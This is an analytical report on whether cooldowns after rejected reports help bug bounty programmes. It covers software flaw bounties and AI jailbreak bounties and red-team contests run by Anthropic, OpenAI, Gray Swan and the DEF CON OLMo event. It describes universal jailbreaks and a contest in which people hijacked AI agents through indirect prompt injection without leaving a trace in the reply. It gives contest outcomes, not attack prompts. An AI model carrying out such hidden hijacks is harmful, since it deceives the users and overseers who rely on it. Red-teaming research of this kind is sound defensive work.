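|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but high-merit reports tripled. Reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive products rose by three a month, with an elasticity of 7.24. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32, but it is clearly above 1. Reports of severe flaws as a group responded no more than other reports, so it would be wrong to conclude that reports of every dangerous flaw depend heavily on pay.

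This wasn't an experiment, and something else may have changed in July 2024. Two other Google programmes that didn't change their posted rewards saw no significant increase, which makes a general rise in activity less likely. A test for a sudden jump in July was inconclusive for flaws overall but significant for flaws in the most sensitive products.

Both experienced and new researchers contributed. After the increase, people who had already reported to the programme found a larger share of the high-merit flaws and of the flaws in the most sensitive products. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. The study's explanation is that professionals choose work by what it pays, while most participants come across a flaw incidentally and report it if the reward is worth the paperwork.

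In the earlier example, a one-round bar cut Ana's income by 21%, or by 8% if she could easily check her doubtful reports. If researchers react to a cooldown as they would to a pay cut of the same size, the 21% cut would reduce reports by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.2, and high-merit reports by about 28% at an elasticity of 1.34. The 8% cut would reduce them by about 2% and 11% respectively. These losses would come on top of the reports that researchers can't send while barred. This estimate is rough at best, because a pause after a disputed verdict may feel quite different from lower pay.

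A programme could easily miss such a loss. Before the increase, high-merit reports accounted for about 4% of the flaws in Google's programme. If they had all stopped, the monthly total would have fallen from 35.4 to 33.9, a drop small enough to look like chance.

### Why reviewers reject reports

Cooldowns are fairer if a rejection usually reflects poor work by the researcher. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,942 published HackerOne reports, including 8,542 that programmes had accepted. It sorts the reasons for rejecting the most common type, reports that a product reveals information it shouldn't, into 15 categories.

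Some of these reasons, such as spam or a problem that nobody can reproduce, suggest poor work. But programmes also reject real findings whose impact they consider too small, flaws in another company's component, and behaviour that the designers accepted to keep a product easy to use. Experience should help a researcher avoid irreproducible reports, but it helps less in guessing how much risk a company has privately decided to accept. The list gives no count for each category, so it doesn't show what share of rejections reflects a lack of skill.

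Twelve of the 15 categories fall under "informative", HackerOne's verdict for reports that contain useful information but need no action. An informative report leaves a researcher's reputation unchanged, while a "not applicable" report lowers it by five points and spam lowers it by ten. All three use up a newcomer's trial report, so HackerOne's pause applies equally to honest misjudgements and junk.

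Zheng and colleagues also looked for bias by comparing 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. They then used a language model trained on past verdicts to find reports that looked invalid from the text alone. Reviewers had accepted 59% of such reports from researchers with high reputations and 31% from those with low ones.

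If the difference is due to bias, newcomers face a harsher cooldown than established researchers for the same work. The chance that three borderline reports are all rejected would be about 7% for a researcher with a high reputation and 33% for one with a low reputation.

Skill could explain much of the gap, though. In one pair, two people reported the same weakness, which lets an attacker trick users into clicking hidden buttons. One company fixed it, while another replied that no sensitive action was possible on the page. The researcher with the better reputation may have picked a page where the weakness mattered. Accepted reports also raise the reputation scores on researchers' public profiles, so for some people a high score may be a result of acceptance rather than a cause of it. The sample is also unusual, because programmes had accepted 86% of these published reports, compared with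 about a quarter of all submissions to HackerOne.

The same study suggests a way to help people judge their own reports. On its own, GPT-5 recognised only 29% of the invalid reports of information disclosure. When it was also given similar past reports and the reasons for any rejections, it recognised 86%, but wrongly dismissed 11% of the valid ones.

If Ben ran 100 of his reports, three of them valid, through such a check and sent only those that passed, he would send about 17, including two or three of the valid ones. His validity rate would rise from 3% to about 16%. Unlike in the earlier example, he would have a reason to think some of his reports were better than others, and a cooldown might make him act on it. The check would probably do worse on fabricated reports like the one curl received in May 2025, because comparing a report with older ones doesn't show whether its debugger output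 is real.

### Bynario and Mysk

Bynario, the Milan startup that reached Apple's cap on open reports, had already reported flaws to Apple before it started using AI. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, it reported eight flaws in 2025, one of which Apple patched that November, and five more in 2026 before it was blocked. Bitdefender adds that the limit took effect automatically, when Bynario had just found a way to take full control of a Mac.

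Apple told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase" to the limit. After the newspaper's questions, Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings. According to Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, an update on 27 July fixed one flaw in the screen-sharing feature that Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, had reported, and an unscheduled update on 6 August fixed another flaw credited to him. The delay was therefore short, but most blocked researchers can't count on a newspaper to ask about their case.

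According to 9to5Mac's *Security Bite*, few people seem to have known about the cap until they reached it, so it can't have deterred many weak reports. A cooldown also deters less if the programme keeps its trigger secret, as Apple does with its 180-day pause.

*No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces Mysk's account of its dispute with Apple over the verdict on a report. Mysk is a team known for finding privacy flaws in Apple's products. It reported a macOS flaw in October 2025 and discussed it with Apple at length. Apple fixed the flaw in March 2026 but, five months after the report, told Mysk that somebody else had reported it first. Mysk received no bounty and announced that it would stop reporting flaws to Apple's bounty programme.

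Mysk doubted the explanation because the flaw had been in all previous versions of macOS, and it seemed unlikely that two people would report it at about the same time. But such coincidences have become much more common now that many researchers use the same AI tools, so Apple may have been right. Mysk also said that Apple had earlier dismissed its reports about the clipboard and the Passwords app, then changed both products without paying.

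Mysk left over a lost bounty and months of waiting, with no cooldown involved. If a duplicate report had also barred the team from reporting its next flaw, the team would have had another reason to leave. Other researchers replied with similar stories. In November a researcher who posts as dawgyg called Apple's programme the worst they had worked on and promised to publish the results of four months' work, including flaws left unreported because they didn't qualify for a bounty.

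These cases show that a limit can delay a report of a serious flaw and that a disputed verdict can make capable people leave, but not how often either happens. Researchers with many followers can attract coverage by complaining publicly, while those who quietly move to another programme go unnoticed. Mysk's account is also only one side of a dispute. Lior Halphon, another researcher who had trouble getting paid by Apple, blamed disorganisation rather than malice.

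Even if many researchers left Apple's bounty programme, that would not show that its limits were to blame, because Apple had also cut rewards. In December 2025, six months before the cap, it cut the reward from $30,500 to $5,000 for completely bypassing the system that controls apps' access to private data. It also cut the reward from $10,000 to $5,000 for escaping the restrictions that confine an app. Csaba Fitzl, a macOS security researcher at Iru, warned that the cuts would shrink an already small group of Mac specialists and tempt more people to sell what they find.

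### Where barred researchers go

Skilled researchers usually have other programmes to choose from, so a bar may hurt the programme that imposes it more than it hurts them. How readily they switch programmes is much less clear. The Google study found that hardly anyone moved between the company's own programmes, probably because each covers different software. None of the newly productive researchers who arrived after the pay rise came from another Google programme. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, but Google had no data on that. The study's authors knew of no research on how easily people replace one company's programme with another.

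Sridhar and Ng tested the question indirectly by checking whether existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. They found no statistically significant effect, but their estimate is so imprecise that ten additional new programmes in a month could mean anything from about two fewer valid reports for each existing programme to one more. The published result therefore leaves open whether researchers move to new programmes. An earlier thesis version, also called *Hacking for Good*, had concluded that new programmes do draw reports away.

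Researchers have a reason to stay with a programme they know well. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, knowing the technology was the fourth most important consideration in choosing a programme, after scope and the two reward factors. One researcher preferred a programme with modest bounties because they knew it well and found more flaws there. Someone who has spent months learning how macOS works can't switch to another programme on the first day of a cooldown and earn the same money.

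A longer cooldown gives a researcher time to learn another programme. After 180 days, the researcher may know the new programme better and have no reason to return. A thirty-day cooldown is less likely to have this effect, especially for people who do this work in their spare time. More than half of the respondents to the rating survey spent under ten hours a week on bounties.

Their incomes also suggest that a cooldown would cost some researchers much more than others. Of those who gave a figure, 78% earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties, so a month shut out of every programme would cost them less than $2,500 on average. About a tenth earned at least $75,000, or more than $6,000 a month. Being barred from a single programme would usually cost less, because they could work on others.

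Top researchers matter most to programmes. Sridhar and Ng cite figures in which 7% of researchers sent nearly 40% of valid reports. Some programmes compete for these researchers with retainers, which pay established researchers to take part regularly, with bonuses for what they find. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, told Sridhar and Ng that the arrangement was attractive. Barring such a researcher after one rejected report would make a competitor's offer more attractive.

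### Newcomers without a record

Exempting people with a good record from cooldowns protects established experts but not researchers who are still building a record. Mårten Mickos, then head of HackerOne, told Sridhar and Ng that it takes at least two or three years to earn a first-rate reputation. During that time, a future expert may look much like anyone else with a few rejected reports.

The vast majority of newcomers to Google's main programme never find a flaw that leads to a product fix or other tracked bug. A strict rule for newcomers would therefore mostly exclude people who weren't going to find anything. But the small group that joined after the pay rise found many flaws in their first six months, and Google could hardly have identified them when they joined.

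Those newcomers would probably cope well with a rule like HackerOne's, which ends the pause after one valid report, but slower learners are at greater risk. Akgul and colleagues found that people value learning almost as much as money, and half of the interviewees called it an integral part of the work. A pause stops beginners from getting verdicts on new attempts, although they can still study published reports, as 18 of the 24 interviewees did. With the same thirty-day pause, a rejection that explains what was wrong would help a slower learner far more than a one-word verdict.

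Newcomers may also be the least likely to leave over money. If HackerOne's managers are right that beginners mainly want experience and exposure, a beginner may wait out a cooldown that would send a professional elsewhere. The danger for beginners is that cooldowns could keep them out entirely. Nobody has followed a group of rejected beginners long enough to find out how many would have become skilled.

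### Researchers who leave because of slow replies

A programme can also lose skilled researchers by doing nothing about bad reports. If the queue grows, sound reports wait longer for a reply, and slow replies were already the biggest complaint in the survey taken before the surge. A cooldown that shortens the queue could keep more skilled researchers than it drives away.

Slow handling frustrates researchers and costs them money, because a flaw that stays unfixed attracts more duplicate reports. Six interviewees blamed duplicates on programmes that took too long to fix flaws. In Mysk's case, about five months passed between the report and the fix, which gave others plenty of time to report the same flaw.

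There is little data on whether faster handling brings more valid reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. They compared each programme's valid reports with its resolution time three months earlier, using the earlier figure because a rush of good reports also slows a programme down. The result wasn't statistically significant. When each programme is compared with itself over time, the estimate is that resolving reports thirty days faster brings roughly one more valid report a month, but the plausible range runs from nearly three more to almost one fewer.

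The one-round bar in the earlier example lost 31% of valid reports, or about 1.2 a month for a programme that receives four. On the central estimate, the programme would have to resolve reports about 35 days faster to make up the loss, which would cut the typical time by two-thirds. In another version of the analysis, the effect of speed was so small that no improvement could make up the loss. Cooldowns could plausibly speed up replies enough to win back the reports they lose, but these data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

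A programme that wants to know whether its cooldown helps good researchers should measure how long valid reports wait for a first human reply. Time to resolution isn't ideal because it includes fixing the flaw, which a cooldown doesn't speed up. According to Google's guidance for researchers, a report may wait a couple of weeks for a security engineer to examine it, and a decision on the reward usually takes another two or three weeks after the engineer accepts it. Fewer bad reports would probably shorten only these two waits.

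It can also make waiting more tolerable without barring anyone. Four interviewees wanted frequent updates when a payout was late, and one called delays acceptable as long as the updates continued. Akgul and colleagues recommend hiring more reviewers first, but suggest regular updates for programmes that can't afford to. Even volunteers could post one notice giving the current waiting time. That wouldn't shorten the queue, but a researcher like Ana would know that her report is still in it.

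## Evidence from jailbreak bounties and AI red-team contests

The surveys and pay studies cover people who look for software flaws. People who test an AI model's behaviour expect most of their attempts to fail, so a failure is weaker evidence of poor work. None of the main jailbreak bounties and red-team contests lists a cooldown in its published rules. Most grade attempts automatically or choose participants in advance, so a cooldown would save them little work. It could save more where anyone can submit and people judge the reports, but reviewers there are also more likely to reject good reports.

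### Who takes part and what they find

Anthropic's bounties are for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions instead of just one. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in an invitation-only round announced in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 now. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people in an early round spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard. To win, they needed one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

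In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreak challenge with eight questions, and four entrants got answers to all eight. For its current bounty, Anthropic reviews applications continuously, and the people it admits can send reports at any time.

OpenAI's biology bounties work similarly. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 in July 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent and made the same offer for GPT-5 that autumn. Both rounds combined a vetted list of trusted testers with new applicants. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company's public safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks.

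Gray Swan's contests are open to adults in most countries, with one account per person and no bots or scripts. Gray Swan says its first contest, in autumn 2024, drew 631 people, who made 100,000 attempts and submitted 10,000 of them for judging. It held its largest contest in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply.

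| Event | Entry | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early bounty | By invitation | 183 | Over 3,000 hours' worth | None | Top prize unclaimed |
| Anthropic's public challenge | Open | 339 | Over 300,000 | 4 entrants answered everything | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | Open | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's later agent contest | Open | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

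In both Gray Swan contests, about 3% of attempts succeeded. Success is much rarer against stronger safeguards. When Anthropic tested a newer version of its safeguard, testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak.

### Cooldowns that come with the platform

These organisers' rules don't bar people for a failed attempt or a rejected report, although Gray Swan disqualifies people who break its rules. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, explicitly does not penalise failed attempts in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* and uses a participant's success rate only to break ties.

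Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), applicants who missed the first intake remained in consideration for later ones without reapplying, which is almost the opposite of a cooldown.

Some people who report to AI companies face a cooldown because the platform imposes one. OpenAI hosts its public safety and security bounties on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, so Bugcrowd's 30-day suspensions apply there. These could affect people who misread OpenAI's scope. Suppose someone sent ten working jailbreaks and OpenAI rejected them all as out of scope. If Bugcrowd counted those reports as invalid, it would review the account and could suspend it, which would also stop the person from reporting software flaws to other companies. The review should prevent most mistaken suspensions.

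Anthropic uses HackerOne, where the cooldown applies only if a programme sets a minimum Signal. Anthropic has little need for a minimum because it chooses its participants individually. Neither platform's rules apply to Google, whose own engineers review its reports (*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*), or to Gray Swan, which runs contests on its own site.

OpenAI has recently put more emphasis on rewarding researchers with good records. In November 2026 it raised its security bounties to as much as $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum includes bonuses for quality and loyalty, and the loyalty scheme has five tiers (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). The scheme should make a Bugcrowd suspension more of a deterrent for established researchers, because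 they would miss out on a larger payment for each report they could have sent. It does not add to the deterrent for someone with a new account, who has no bonus to lose.

### Why the same report can pass or fail

Because a model's responses vary, a working attack can fail when a reviewer tests it. Suppose a reviewer checks whether an attack meets OpenAI's 50% requirement by running it five times, and accepts it if it works at least three times. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail this test about 32% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would have the same chance of passing.

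More runs reduce the risk of error, but they take time. If the reviewer ran the attack 20 times and required ten successes, the chance of wrongly rejecting the better attack would fall to about 13%. A programme that barred people after a single rejection would still shut out about one in eight researchers with an attack that good.

Reviewers must also decide whether an output is harmful. OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" for some kinds of agent misbehaviour and considers certain other findings case by case. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about what is easy to find.

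*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes harder cases from a 2024 bounty at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The bounty, which followed a similar event there in 2023, invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some answers were harmful only if the user meant to misuse them, and others were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another.

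While handling reports, the organisers also discovered that they had set up OLMo's safety filter to be more permissive than they intended. This made jailbreaks easier, but participants could not have known about the mistake. A careful researcher could therefore report a result that was partly due to it.

A programme may also change its rules while people are working. When OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent, it announced that GPT-5.5 would be out of scope after 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6. A jailbreak that worked only on GPT-5.5 could have earned up to $50,000 on 27 July but nothing a day later. At DEF CON, one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. In response, the organisers changed the model's documentation to rule out that use, so the same finding would no longer have contradicted the documentation.

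A security researcher reported two ways of jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude, and the company marked them as resolved, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). The researcher says that one of them still worked when retested later with exactly the same prompts, and that Anthropic didn't reply. This is only the researcher's account. If a programme with a cooldown treated a second report of the same problem as a duplicate and counted duplicates as rejections, it could bar somebody for reporting that a fix had failed.

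### How often graders disagree

How often graders disagree depends heavily on the question they have to answer. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), people rated responses on a six-point scale from a refusal to "extremely harmful". They gave the same rating only 65.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.533. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, but even these can change a verdict if the programme's cutoff lies between the two ratings.

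People agree more when they judge only whether the model answered the question. Three people sorted the 400 responses used in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) into failures, partial successes and successes, and they agreed closely (alpha = 0.823). The three annotators in *JailMeter* (2026) also agreed closely on whether responses were complete, clear and on topic. Programmes with a fixed list of questions, like the biology bounties, should therefore reach more consistent verdicts than programmes that ask for any plausible harm.

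Even with a fixed list, some cases require judgement. Anthropic judged that only one of the four entrants who passed its public challenge had clearly used a universal jailbreak. It considered another case borderline, partly because the entrant had supplied parts of one answer. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid all four entrants, which brought the total to $55,000. A rule that treated near misses as failures would have penalised people whose work Anthropic chose to reward.

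Automatic graders disagree with people as well as with each other. Mu compared six of them on the same human-labelled responses. One set contained 330 responses in which the model hadn't refused, including 73 that people had judged to be successful jailbreaks. These counts follow from the error rates that Mu reports for three of the graders:

| Grader | Successful jailbreaks wrongly rejected (of 73) | Failed jailbreaks wrongly accepted (of 257) |
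|---|---|---|
| JADES | 6 | 10 |
| StrongReject | 8 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench | 18 | 30 |

All three used the same underlying language model, so the difference comes from how they structure the question. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, while JailbreakBench uses one overall verdict. If a single rejection triggered a cooldown, a researcher who submitted a successful jailbreak would have about an 8% chance of being barred under JADES and a 25% chance under JailbreakBench.

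The choice of grading model also affects the measured success rate. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates from two newer AI judges differed by about 30% for each of two models under attack.

The hardest cases may have no dependable answer. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an AI grader judged each response five times, and one person labelled 618 responses without seeing its verdicts. When the grader's five judgments were split, the person agreed with its final verdict 56% of the time, no better than chance. The grader recognised 69% of all the responses that the person considered successful attacks. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult responses, so the grader would do better on a typical batch. The person also changed about 7% of their own verdicts when judging 124 of the responses again.

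In Azrieli's contest, noise like this makes more good entrants sit out and lets more weak ones through. How much this matters in practice depends on who judges the attempts and how much of a burden a failed one is to them.

### When a program does the grading

Automatic grading means that failed attempts create very little work for the organiser. Grading the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 Gray Swan contest by hand, at one minute each, would have taken 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* instead promised participants an instant verdict from a panel of AI judges so that they could refine their attacks.

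In the later agent contest, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about one attempt in four, and about one submission in eight succeeded. Participants screened their own attempts without any penalty, since they could see that most had failed.

A cooldown would have prevented much of the useful work. The average participant made 146 submissions and had about 19 successes. At that success rate, a person would on average reach ten straight failures, the number that prompts a review at Bugcrowd, after 23 submissions. A one-day pause after every rejected submission would have been harsher, leaving the average participant with about two successes over the two main weeks. People might have chosen their submissions more carefully, but to get as many successes as before, they would have needed well over half of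 their submissions to succeed instead of one in eight.

Later attempts were also useful. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. However, the later successes may have been less valuable than the early ones. For the benchmark they built from the results, the researchers kept at most nine attacks per combination of model and task, 2,679 in all. The contest could therefore have produced fewer than its 8,648 successes without researchers losing as large a share of what they learned from it.

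In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and four entrants did in the last two. They had probably failed many times first, since the average participant had almost 900 exchanges with the model. A cooldown of even a few days after a failed attempt could easily have kept them from finishing.

One reasonable argument for limiting attempts is that it would make a contest more like a real attack. Anthropic pointed out that its automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, who would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. In real use, Anthropic could also investigate people who repeatedly set off its safeguards. But if the aim is to find weaknesses before criminals do, unlimited attempts are more useful.

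Automatic grading also makes mistakes, but in a contest these needn't do much harm. Anthropic's grader returned a refusal instead of a verdict on about 1% of submissions, and most of the people affected ran the grader again. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grading process. With a cooldown, anyone wrongly failed would have had to wait before trying again.

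Appeals still take up scarce human time. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, experts from AISI and its American counterpart reviewed disputed verdicts. If people appealed against every failure, a limit on appeals would save the experts time without slowing anybody's search. When an appeal succeeded, Gray Swan counted the original submission time, so participants didn't lose their place in the race for a prize because of a wrong verdict. A platform with a cooldown could similarly restore the time a person lost to a rejection it later overturned.

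### When people judge all comers

Automatic grading works best when organisers know what they are looking for. In the agent contest, most scenarios had a specific forbidden action, and a program checked whether the agent had taken it. The DEF CON bounty's organisers instead asked for any systematic way OLMo failed to match its documentation. The 495 participants produced 200 reports, and McGregor and colleagues compared judging each one to a small peer review. They paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

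The reviewers began with quick checks and looked closely only at reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common mistake was to show that one prompt produced a bad answer, when the organisers wanted evidence of a pattern. These participants were following the habits of their own field, software security, where a single working exploit is usually enough.

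One participant, a security engineer, submitted only single prompts in his early reports. The reviewers rejected these at first, then introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. At the end of the first day they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which frustrated him again. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid.

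The event lasted two days, so even a one-day cooldown after his first rejection would have kept him out for half of it. His early reports were rejected because he was unfamiliar with the rules, and he needed feedback and another try. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without the small early payments. This one successful case doesn't show how many other rejected participants would have improved, but it is the closest these programmes come to direct evidence of what they could lose by imposing a cooldown.

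Leniency also caused a problem, because the $50 awards encouraged people to mass-produce simple jailbreaks. The organisers therefore withdrew the awards for that category, but they did not bar anyone. This reduced the incentive to send easy reports and left the same people free to send better ones.

After spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match the data that came with them, McGregor and colleagues wrote that a commercial programme should block the people responsible. They also recommended a reputation system like Bugcrowd's to reduce the reviewers' workload. They didn't propose blocking people merely for misunderstanding the criteria. A cooldown based on this distinction would apply to misleading evidence but not to an honest report of a flaw that turned out to be too minor.

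Reviewers for AI programmes can be particularly hard to replace, because they may need to know law, medicine or chemistry as well as computing. The DEF CON team had legal experts on hand and looked up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. A company with only one or two suitable experts has a stronger reason to restrict bad reports. But when those experts are overloaded, other staff may have to judge reports outside their field, and more good researchers would then face cooldowns because of the staff's mistakes.

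### When the organiser chooses the participants

Invited programmes do most of their filtering before anyone sends a report. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty submit a form with their name, affiliation and experience. Reading one short application takes much less time than checking a series of technical reports, and someone who sends unchecked AI output is less likely to get in. If such a person does get in, the organiser can remove them individually.

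A cooldown would mostly affect people whom the organiser had already judged capable. In Anthropic's bounty, someone who found a universal jailbreak during a cooldown could not report it through the programme. They could not publish it either, because participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem.

The participant might also be unsure whether they could keep testing. Anthropic gives people in its bounty free access to a version of its latest model, but only for authorised testing. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced standard legal protections for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, including limited exemptions from companies' terms of service. A programme with a cooldown would need to make clear whether these protections still applied during it.

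Choosing participants in advance may exclude capable people who lack a suitable affiliation or record. Anthropic's results are only weak evidence of this. Its invited group found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, while the public found one in about 3,700 hours. But the public tested a different version of the safeguard and faced eight questions instead of ten, so their task may have been easier.

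Open contests can help newcomers build the record that invited programmes require. In 2025 Gray Swan set aside $5,000 to pay $100 to each of the first 50 new users to succeed, and offered the ten most successful participants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. The $300,000 contest it launched in October 2026 is also meant to find new talent among people of all backgrounds, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. A beginner can fail hundreds of times in such a contest without taking up reviewers' time, then apply to a private bounty with evidence of what they can do.
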